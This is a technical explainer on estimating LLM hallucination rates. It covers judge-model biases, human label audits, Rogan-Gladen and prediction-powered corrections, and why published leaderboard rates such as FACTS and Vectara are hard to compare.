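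Studies of whether LLM judges favour their own output mostly concern which response a judge prefers. A judge has less room for favouritism when it only has to match a name or a date. Tamber and colleagues looked for this bias in hallucination labels and found little. As a FaithJudge judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 hallucinations for o3-mini and 31 for itself, while the two other judges both ranked Gemini first. ChatGPT's leniency in the FActScore tests wasn't favouritism either, because when judging from memory it overrated InstructGPT's biographies even more than its own.

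Prompt wording can matter more than the choice between two strong judges. Tamber and colleagues gave six models three prompts for detecting hallucinations in summaries. The RAGAS prompt checks a list of claims, and the other two check the whole summary. These are the average balanced accuracies over four datasets:

| Judge | RAGAS prompt | FACTS Grounding prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
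| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |

No prompt is best for every judge. Llama 3.3 70B scores seven points higher than Qwen 2.5 72B with the FACTS Grounding prompt, but two points lower with the step-by-step prompt. On the meeting summaries alone, switching between those prompts changed Qwen's score from 68.8% to 83.4%. The number of items in a prompt can also affect agreement. When *DocScope* gave Qwen3.6-Plus several at once, its kappa fell by 0.05. A judge's agreement figure therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

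Length can affect labels too. SimpleQA's original judge graded some responses inconsistently, including correct answers with extra information. But longer responses may be better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. *PRIMEAPE* measures length bias as the difference between how often a judge prefers the longer response and how often people do.

Less measured evidence exists on how a confident tone affects a judge's labels. Some rubrics call for different labels on hedged and confident answers, so a label that changes with tone isn't always a mistake. An evaluator could test for bias by rewriting a set of responses to sound more or less certain, without changing the answer each one gives, and checking whether the labels change.

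*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists "knowledge bias" among the known systematic errors of judges. One source of this bias is outdated knowledge. For example, a judge whose training data stop in 2023 could, without a reference answer, mark "Han Kang" wrong as the winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Literature. A reference answer prevents this only if the judge follows it rather than its training data, as Alansari and colleagues' prompt instructs. Including some recent facts in the human-labelled sample would show whether the judge does this.

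### When the human label is wrong

The agreement figures above are based on human labels, which can also be wrong. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, for instance. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in QAGS-C and SummEval, two older sets of news summaries with human labels. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label every summary, give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage they found. They counted a case as disputed unless the two models and the original label all agreed.

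Two of the authors then reviewed all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They chose the hallucination label in 83% of the QAGS-C cases and 73% of the SummEval cases. The published results also show how often they overturned the original label:

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Final label is "hallucination" | 34 | 73 |
| Original label overturned | 22 | 78 |
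| Changed from sound to hallucination | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from hallucination to sound | 6 | 22 |

Most of the changes marked hallucinations that the original annotators had apparently missed. When Gemini alone disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with it in about three-quarters of cases on both datasets, but they agreed with GPT-5 Mini in only one of 12 such cases on QAGS-C and three of ten on SummEval.

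This is good evidence that reviewers overturn some human labels when they check them again. The 22 overturned labels are 9% of QAGS-C, enough to make a very accurate judge look mediocre. But the study can't show that the new labels are right, because the reviewers saw the original label and the models' reasons before they decided. A persuasive reason can draw their attention to a small flaw or convince them of a doubtful objection. Alansari and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the judge's labels from their annotator.

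If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the new label, and two of those votes came from the models. Measuring the same models' accuracy against the new labels is partly circular. In the 21 QAGS-C cases where both models had disagreed with the original label, a review could only leave their accuracy unchanged or raise it.

The study also cannot provide an error rate for either dataset, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed. All three could have missed the same hallucination. On QAGS-C, this left 194 of the 235 labels unchecked. To find out how many of those were wrong, the reviewers would have needed to relabel a random sample of them without seeing any earlier labels.

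## Checking a judge against people and correcting its rate

A judge's agreement with people in someone else's study is weak evidence of how well it will agree with them on a new set of answers. An evaluator can check this by having people label a few hundred of the new answers, and can use the same labels to correct the hallucination rate estimated from the judge's labels. This works for both factuality and faithfulness if the people and the judge apply the same standard.

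### The audit

1. **Draw the sample.** Pick answers at random from every combination of subject model, topic and judge verdict (flagged or passed), and record what share of each group the sample contains.
2. **Label it blind.** Two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, the subject model's name or each other's labels.
3. **Measure their agreement.** Calculate Cohen's kappa before they discuss anything, then have them settle their disagreements so that each answer has one final label.
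4. **Tabulate the judge's errors.** Count missed hallucinations and false alarms separately for each subject model.
5. **Repeat** when the judge, its prompt or the subject models change.

Sampling by verdict helps because a random sample may contain too few hallucinations to measure sensitivity. But it changes the mix of answers, so the evaluator has to weight each group by its real size. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and people label those 100 plus a random 100 of the 900 that passed. They find 80 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 5 among the others. In the sample, the judge caught 80 of 85 hallucinations, or 94%. But the 5 it missed represent about 45 in the full set, so its estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

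Labellers who see the judge's verdict may be more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) audited a judge that decided whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue, using a labelling form that showed the verdict. Relabelling 59 titles with the verdict hidden gave the same label for 94.9% of them. However, the second form also listed different catalogue entries, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the verdict influenced the labels.

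The labellers' evidence should be independent of the judge too. In an earlier round, Ravikumar filled the form with catalogue entries from the matching program under test. Any entry the program missed was also missing from the form, so the program appeared to miss nothing, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

Labelling everything twice takes a lot of work, so some researchers do it for only part of the sample. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), one person labelled 900 short answers and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. For *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, three experts labelled the same 200 examples, and the GPT-4 judge matched their consensus on 97%.

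When only the judge changes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the same answers and reuse the existing human labels. A new subject model produces new answers, and people have to label some of those.

An audit can also show that the judge is applying the wrong standard. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators labelled answers for factual correctness, but one of their prompts told the judge to flag anything the short reference answer didn't support. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of Mistral 7B's answers, while people flagged 51%. It passed only three of the 147 sound answers, so no formula can recover a useful rate from its labels. When told to flag only contradictions and false claims, GPT-5.4 flagged 59%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate changed much less, from 54% with the first prompt to 52% with the second.

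### What 200 labels can show

If a judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 90% agreement on 200 answers, this gives ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Sensitivity is less certain because it is estimated only from the hallucinations. If 40 of the 200 answers are hallucinations and the judge catches 32, its sensitivity is 80%, give or take 12 points. Sampling by verdict doesn't fully solve this. In the example with 1,000 answers, 5 of the 100 passed answers checked were hallucinations. The true share among passed answers could plausibly be 2% to 11%, so sensitivity could be about 45% to 80%.

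High agreement can also hide lopsided errors. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers but flagged 8.5% of the correct ones. If a subject model gave false answers 5% of the time, a judge with those error rates would report 13%. (The 95.3% is also somewhat flattering, because the researchers first discarded answers that the judge had flagged and then passed on a second check.)

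The evaluator should fix the number of labels in advance. Someone who keeps labelling until the result looks good will tend to stop when chance has pushed the estimate in their favour, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the labelling stops.

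### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once the evaluator knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra gives the true hallucination rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the rate that the judge reports, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the hallucinations and, by mistake, a share $1-Sp$ of the sound answers, so

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

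$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In Collot and colleagues' derivation, a judge shrinks the gap between two models by a factor equal to the formula's denominator.

FaithJudge's results on FaithBench make a good example. With 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries flagged and 176 of 203 sound ones passed, its sensitivity is 0.813 and its specificity 0.867. If it reports a rate of 20%, the formula gives

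$$\theta = \frac{0.20 + 0.867 - 1}{0.813 + 0.867 - 1} = \frac{0.067}{0.680} \approx 10\%$$

False alarms make up about 12 of the 20 reported points. Real hallucinations make up only about 8, because the judge also misses some. The same error rates give these results for other models:

| True hallucination rate | Rate FaithJudge would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 41% |
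| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 68% |

The judge's reported rate is too high for models whose true hallucination rate is below about 42% and too low for models above that. This fits Tamber and colleagues' results on FaithBench, where FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries than people did for Command R, Mistral and Qwen, which had some of the highest hallucination rates in that test.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the judge's raw rate. If the judge labels $n$ answers, and people have labelled $m_1$ hallucinations and $m_0$ sound answers to measure its errors, the variance is approximately

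$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

For 1,000 summaries with a reported rate of 20%, this gives a corrected rate of 10% ± 7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 203 sound summaries. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing up the human labels gives about 3.4 sound summaries for every hallucinated one in this case, but the FaithBench counts include nearly two hallucinated summaries for every sound one.

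Labelling 599 of the new model's summaries by hand would give a margin of about ±2.4 points. The correction is attractive mainly because the labels it needs already exist. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge works better than using the same number of labels on the test answers themselves. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be better when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%.

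### When borrowed error rates mislead

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors as often on the new answers as it did on the labelled ones. That is doubtful for FaithJudge, because FaithBench consists of deliberately hard cases. On ordinary articles the judge probably raises fewer false alarms. If its specificity there were 97%, a reported rate of 20% would imply a true rate of about 22% instead of 10%. The correction can even produce an impossible result, since the FaithBench error rates turn a reported rate of 5% into −12%.

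A judge's error rates can also differ between subject models, for example because one model's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 answers. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers from each model, but it catches 90% of A's hallucinations and only 60% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucinations | 100 | 140 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 90 | 84 |
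| Sound answers flagged | 45 | 43 |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| True rate | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Model B looks better although it hallucinates more. Correcting both models' rates with the judge's error rates on model A gives 10.0% and 9.1%, so the order is still wrong. Using the same error rates for every model can never change their order, because the correction subtracts the same number from each rate and divides by the same number. It only widens the gaps between models, including gaps caused by the judge's errors.

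Valjakka and colleagues' data show a complete reversal when the small model Llama 3 8B was the judge, even with the prompt for factual correctness. The fourth column below gives rates corrected with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using error rates pooled over all three subject models.

| Subject model | Rate from people | Rate from the judge | Corrected with pooled error rates | Share of hallucinations caught |
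|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 22.3% | 57.2% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 20.7% | 51.6% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 12.7% | 24.9% | 24% |

The judge missed three-quarters of Mistral 7B's hallucinations and ranked it best of the three models, although people ranked it worst. The pooled correction increased Mistral 7B's false lead.

Stronger judges ranked these three models correctly, but they could still reverse the order of two models with closer rates. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 0.3 points too low for Gemma to 7.7 points too high for Mistral. If its errors varied as much between two current models, it could reverse a true gap of up to 8 points. Claude Opus 4.7's errors differed by at most 3.6 points.

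Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a larger judge reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Gemma 4 31B judged whether each answer was correct from the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's ratings put it 11.5 points behind, because the judge accepted 98% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen increased the false deficit to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

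Fiedler therefore recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each subject model, with confidence intervals, before using shared error rates. A clear difference in this value between models is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can mislead even when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the value did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind.

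### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's rate on a large set of answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a small labelled set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator for a rate as

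$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers and $m$ is the number of labelled ones. For labelled answer $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the judge flags it and $Y_j$ is 1 if people do.

Suppose people label a random 200 of 5,000 answers and find 28 hallucinations (14%). The judge flags 42 of the 200 (21%), 22 correctly and 20 wrongly. It also flags 20% of the other 4,800 answers. Its rate on the labelled answers is 7 points too high, so PPI subtracts 7 points from 20% to get an estimate of 13%.

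Plain PPI gives the judge's labels full weight even when the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human rate on the labelled answers and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's rate on the same answers. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence on the estimate, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is plain PPI. The evaluator chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the estimate's variance, which is about 0.47 in this example.

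| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.0% | ±1.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 14.0% | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 12.5% | ±7.1 points |
| PPI | 13.0% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 13.5% | ±4.0 points |

Using the judge alone gives the worst estimate but the smallest margin of error, because that margin accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. Plain PPI does slightly worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but the 4,800 judge labels improve the result about as much as another 90 human labels would have.

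Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI never has a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled answers are a random sample of those being tested. PPI loses this advantage if the labels come from elsewhere. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinations and passes 90% of sound answers, whichever model wrote them. If the labels come from an old model with a true hallucination rate of 30%, the judge flags 31% of that model's answers, so PPI subtracts one point. On a new model with a true rate of 10%, the judge flags 17%. PPI then estimates 16%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 10%.

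Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but their argument holds only if the judge has the same error rates for both models, and the reversals above show that it may not. Labelling some answers from every subject model and using PPI++ is safer, though it costs more. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results did not influence which items people labelled.

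### How far corrections have moved published rates

The correction changed the rate most in Fiedler's test on law questions. The judge, Mistral Large, estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 72%, but it was 33%. PPI++ estimated 37%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 45%. On the biology questions, PPI++ also restored the correct order of the two models, but it estimated Gemma 3's lead at 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval, but the new interval excluded the true lead.

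Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 400 to 500 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, treating a tenth as the labelled set. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, too wide to be useful. Intervals from the raw judge labels were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. Judges usually agree with people more closely on short factual answers than on which answer people prefer, which is what these votes record, so intervals for short factual answers should be narrower.

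Lee and colleagues used similar votes for six older models. The Rogan-Gladen correction removed nearly all the average bias, but its 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this task was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct human labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Ravikumar applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to hallucination rates, the share of recommended titles that were not in the catalogue. For Amazon toys, the four models' rates ranged from 49.3% to 61.0% before correction and from 44.4% to 65.4% after it. For films, the raw rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative because the raw rates were lower than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate of 2.5%. That estimate came from one false alarm among 40 labels, and the film sample had only three more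 labels, all for real hallucinations, which the judge classified correctly. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

When a judge reports a rate below its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative, and some researchers replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that looks for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and has a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. A zero produced this way is a sign that the judge can't measure a rate that low, and the upper end of the confidence interval is more informative.

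When the number of human labels limits precision, adding more judge labels improves it little. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human labels narrowed a confidence interval only from 9.4 to 8.0 points, because the judge produced so many false positives. About 75 more human labels would have narrowed it by roughly as much.

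## Comparing published hallucination rates

Someone who reads a hallucination rate in an announcement or a news story usually lacks the human labels needed to correct a judge's rate, and first has to find out what the number counts. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 news questions it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, with its own model grading the answers. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% of those same answers contained a factual error. Only the 36% figure resembles a hallucination rate.

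Benchmarks that count only factual errors also differ in which wrong answers they count. *HalluScore* (2026) treats a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error but not a hallucination, because the model doesn't present it as fact. SimpleQA's judge marks the same answer wrong. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions wrongly, ten of them hesitantly, its hallucination rate is 20% under HalluScore's rule and 30% under SimpleQA's.

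The judge and the task can matter even more. In 2025, Vectara ran two faithfulness leaderboards, one with HHEM and one with FaithJudge. The figures below come from Vectara's page of April 2025 and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Subject model | HHEM leaderboard | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.65% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.94% |

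The model with the lowest rate of the three on one leaderboard has the highest on the other. FaithJudge is better at catching hallucinations, but its leaderboard also covers question answering and turning data into text, as Tamber and colleagues explain, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. (The Gemini entry on the HHEM leaderboard was also an experimental version.)

Even careful readers can mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. The top models on Vectara's leaderboard had hallucination rates of 1.3% to 2.9% one year and 1.8% to 5.4% the next, after Vectara had switched to longer, harder articles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives these ranges, says the later results reflect a different set of models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose for a single model, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B. It had the lowest rate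 on both Vectara (2025)'s August list, at 0.6%, and Stanford's later chart, at 1.8%.

### The FACTS Leaderboard

Google's FACTS Leaderboard, launched in December 2025, uses four tests (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The Grounding test measures faithfulness, and the other three mainly measure factuality.

| Test | Task | An answer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | it matches the reference answer |
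| Search | Answer a harder question, often in several steps, with a search tool | it matches the reference answer |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | it covers the essential facts on a human-written list and contradicts nothing |
| Grounding | Write a long answer from a supplied document | the document supports every claim that needs support, and the answer addresses the request |

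Each test has public and private questions, and a model's accuracy is the average over both. The *FACTS Score* is the plain average of the four accuracies. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 questions, while Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, holds the private ones and runs the tests. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 15 models at 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1 and GPT-5 at 61.8.

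Subtracting the FACTS Score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because a model also loses marks for declining to answer, being vague or leaving things out. On Multimodal, for example, the judge found contradictions in 35.3% of GPT-5's answers and 42.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But GPT-5's accuracy was lower (44.1% compared with 46.1%) because it omitted essential facts more often.

Models rank quite differently on the four tests. The table gives the positions of seven of the 15 models.

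| Subject model | FACTS Score | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| o3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 2 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between Search and Grounding is 0.04, so a model's rank on one doesn't predict its rank on the other. The highest correlation between any two tests is 0.54. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. The models were also all fairly strong commercial ones, and adding much weaker models would probably raise the correlations.

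The plain average is influenced most by the test with the widest spread of scores. Parametric accuracies range over 61 points and Search accuracies over 24. Grok 4 finishes above Claude Opus 4.5 because it leads by 28 points on Parametric and 2 on Search, although Opus 4.5 is 7 points ahead on Grounding and more than 13 ahead on Multimodal. For someone choosing a model to answer from company documents, the Grounding score is a better guide than the average.

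The Grounding score averages the verdicts of two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses, GPT-5 passed only 73% of the responses that people had labelled sound, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%. If those rates hold on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. The best model scored 74.2%, so the judges' false alarms may explain much of its shortfall from 100%.

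By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores on Parametric (78.93%) and Search (85.56%), according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Both scores are about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's at launch, a difference close to the margin of error.

### Three models on five benchmarks

Newer models have replaced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but several groups tested these three within a few months of each other, so they are useful for comparing benchmarks. The SimpleQA figures come from Kalai and colleagues' experiment with the penalty rule hidden, and the HalluHard figures come from Fan and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 with extended thinking. For FACTS Parametric and Search, wrong answers are those that were neither correct nor declined.

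| Benchmark | Search tool | What the percentage counts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 28% | 44% | 30% |
| FACTS Parametric | No | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 22.2% | 31.0% | 55.5% |
| FACTS Search | Yes | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| FACTS Grounding | No, document supplied | Answers that failed | 31.0% | 30.4% | 37.9% |
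| HalluHard | No | Claims without a real, supporting source, or faulty programming answers | 61.9% | 53.8% (GPT-5.2) | 60.0% |

Opus 4.5 has a hallucination rate of 60% on Parametric and 10% on Search. It gives the most wrong answers of the three models on Parametric and the fewest on Search, though its lead over Gemini 3 Pro on Search could be due to chance. The search tool is the most likely reason for the difference between its two rates. Opus 4.5 declined to answer about as often on both tests (14.0% and 16.9%), and the Search questions are hardly easier, since many need several steps.

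Opus 4.5's share of wrong answers nearly doubles from SimpleQA to Parametric, although both test memory and its accuracy differs by only about 6 points. The main difference is that it declined about 33% of the SimpleQA questions and 14% of the Parametric ones. Some Parametric questions look like search queries ("kevin abstract hometown"), which the model may be more likely to answer than full questions, but different settings could also be responsible. GPT-5 does worse on SimpleQA than on Parametric, perhaps partly because SimpleQA selected questions that OpenAI's models had got wrong.

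Gemini 3 Pro failed 31.0% of the time on Grounding, but 13.6% of its summaries failed on Vectara's newer leaderboard. Both tests measure faithfulness and fail a whole response for one unsupported claim. Grounding also fails vague answers, covers tasks other than summarization, and has the false alarms described above. HalluHard's rates are the highest because its questions are difficult and its rule on sources is strict.

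The table below rescores the Parametric results with three denominators and adds GPT-5 mini, which declined 67.6% of the questions.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 22% | 31% | 56% | 16% |
| questions the model attempted | 22% | 36% | 65% | 50% |
| questions the model did not get right | 94% | 70% | 80% | 20% |

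Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate in the second row and the highest in the third, which uses AA-Omniscience's denominator. It answered the most questions correctly and almost never declined to answer the others. Newer models' rankings also depend on the measure, as those of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 did on AA-Omniscience.

### How well metrics agree with each other and with people

Different metrics can also give conflicting results for the same responses. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of metric on dialogue and question-answering data, including responses generated for the study with 37 open models, and found only weak correlations between most of the metrics. It did not test FActScore or HHEM, and several of the metrics it did test mainly measure a response's overlap with a reference text, so the results are more relevant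 to older research than to today's leaderboards.

An LLM judge agreed best with human labels on average, with an F1 of 0.74, where guessing would get 0.50 to 0.56. The paper calls this judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies the model as GPT-4o mini. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another. A metric validated on one dataset may therefore do no better than guessing on another, even for the same kind of text.

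Some of the apparent agreement between metrics was what the paper's subtitle calls a "mirage". On two datasets, a pair of metrics were both right about more than 80% of the responses because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were. An evaluator can catch this by checking how often each metric labels a response as free of hallucination.

Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Gemma models often declined to answer. This lowered their score on a metric that compares a response with the reference text, but improved their scores from Critic and the LLM judge. Both ways of scoring refusals are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about Gemma.

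The LLM judge may have been too strict on TruthfulQA, a test of factuality. Its instructions were to count an answer as hallucinated if it agreed with the reference answers but added anything, even if true. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of a similar rule by deleting the additions from short answers and running their judge again. The share of sound answers that it wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

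More recent work suggests that two measures agree better when they depend on the same ability. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared models' FActScores on Chinese descriptions of people and things with their ability to locate hallucinated passages. The correlation was 0.83 (0.74 for ranks), and the researchers suggest that both tasks draw on memorised facts. On FACTS, by contrast, the rank correlation between Parametric, which tests memory, and Grounding, which supplies the facts, is 0.28.

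*Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, notes that rates are also hard to compare because some benchmarks label whole answers, while others label the exact words that are false. When benchmarks label exact words, scores can change substantially depending on where annotators start and end the false passage.

### Memorised questions, hard questions and changing answers

A model can also score well because a benchmark's questions and answers were in its training data, even if it is no more reliable on other questions. Averaging in private questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If training on the public Parametric questions raised a model's accuracy on them by 20 points, its published accuracy would still rise by 10, because the public and private questions count equally. Publishing the two scores separately, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience v1.1, would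 show the difference.

Writing new questions for each test is another safeguard. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared how 20 models ranked for hallucination on fixed tests and on newly generated questions. The top four kept their places, but the models moved 3.5 places on average and as many as nine. Of the 190 pairs of models, 77.9% stayed in the same order. Memorisation is one possible cause of the changes, but the new questions may also differ in subject and difficulty.

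Benchmark makers keep a test hard by looking for questions that models fail, and the choice of models can affect the ranking. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered incorrectly. They chose open-weight models so that the filter wouldn't single out any commercial model on the leaderboard. For Search, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and that model then came last of the 15. The filter may have contributed to that result, but it can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th while Gemini 3 Pro came first.

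Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 2% of 10,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, so every model fails them, and all the filter models also fail the same 20% of the sound questions. The filter keeps 200 faulty questions and 1,960 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 2% to 9%. Cheng and colleagues rightly had three people verify each Parametric question after filtering.

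Finally, a model may give different answers to the same question. For a benchmark designed to measure this, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff labelled the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* lists five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Recurring faults included giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

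TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a news report in Turkish, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes several errors:

- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025 on some days and incorrectly said 2022 on others.
- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
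- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the current rate of asylum support, which had been £9.95 since June 2025.
- On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 from a total of 14,526 that also included 1 August.

The benchmark's 22 questions cover few subjects, but repeating them daily shows variation that a single run would miss. A chatbot with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any given day would usually get between 14 and 21 right, so a one-day test could report an error rate anywhere from 5% to 36%. With 2,000 questions, the rate would seldom move by more than two points from day to day, but people who asked the same question twice would still often get different answers. Evaluators should therefore report how often individual answers change as well as how much the overall error rate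 changes.

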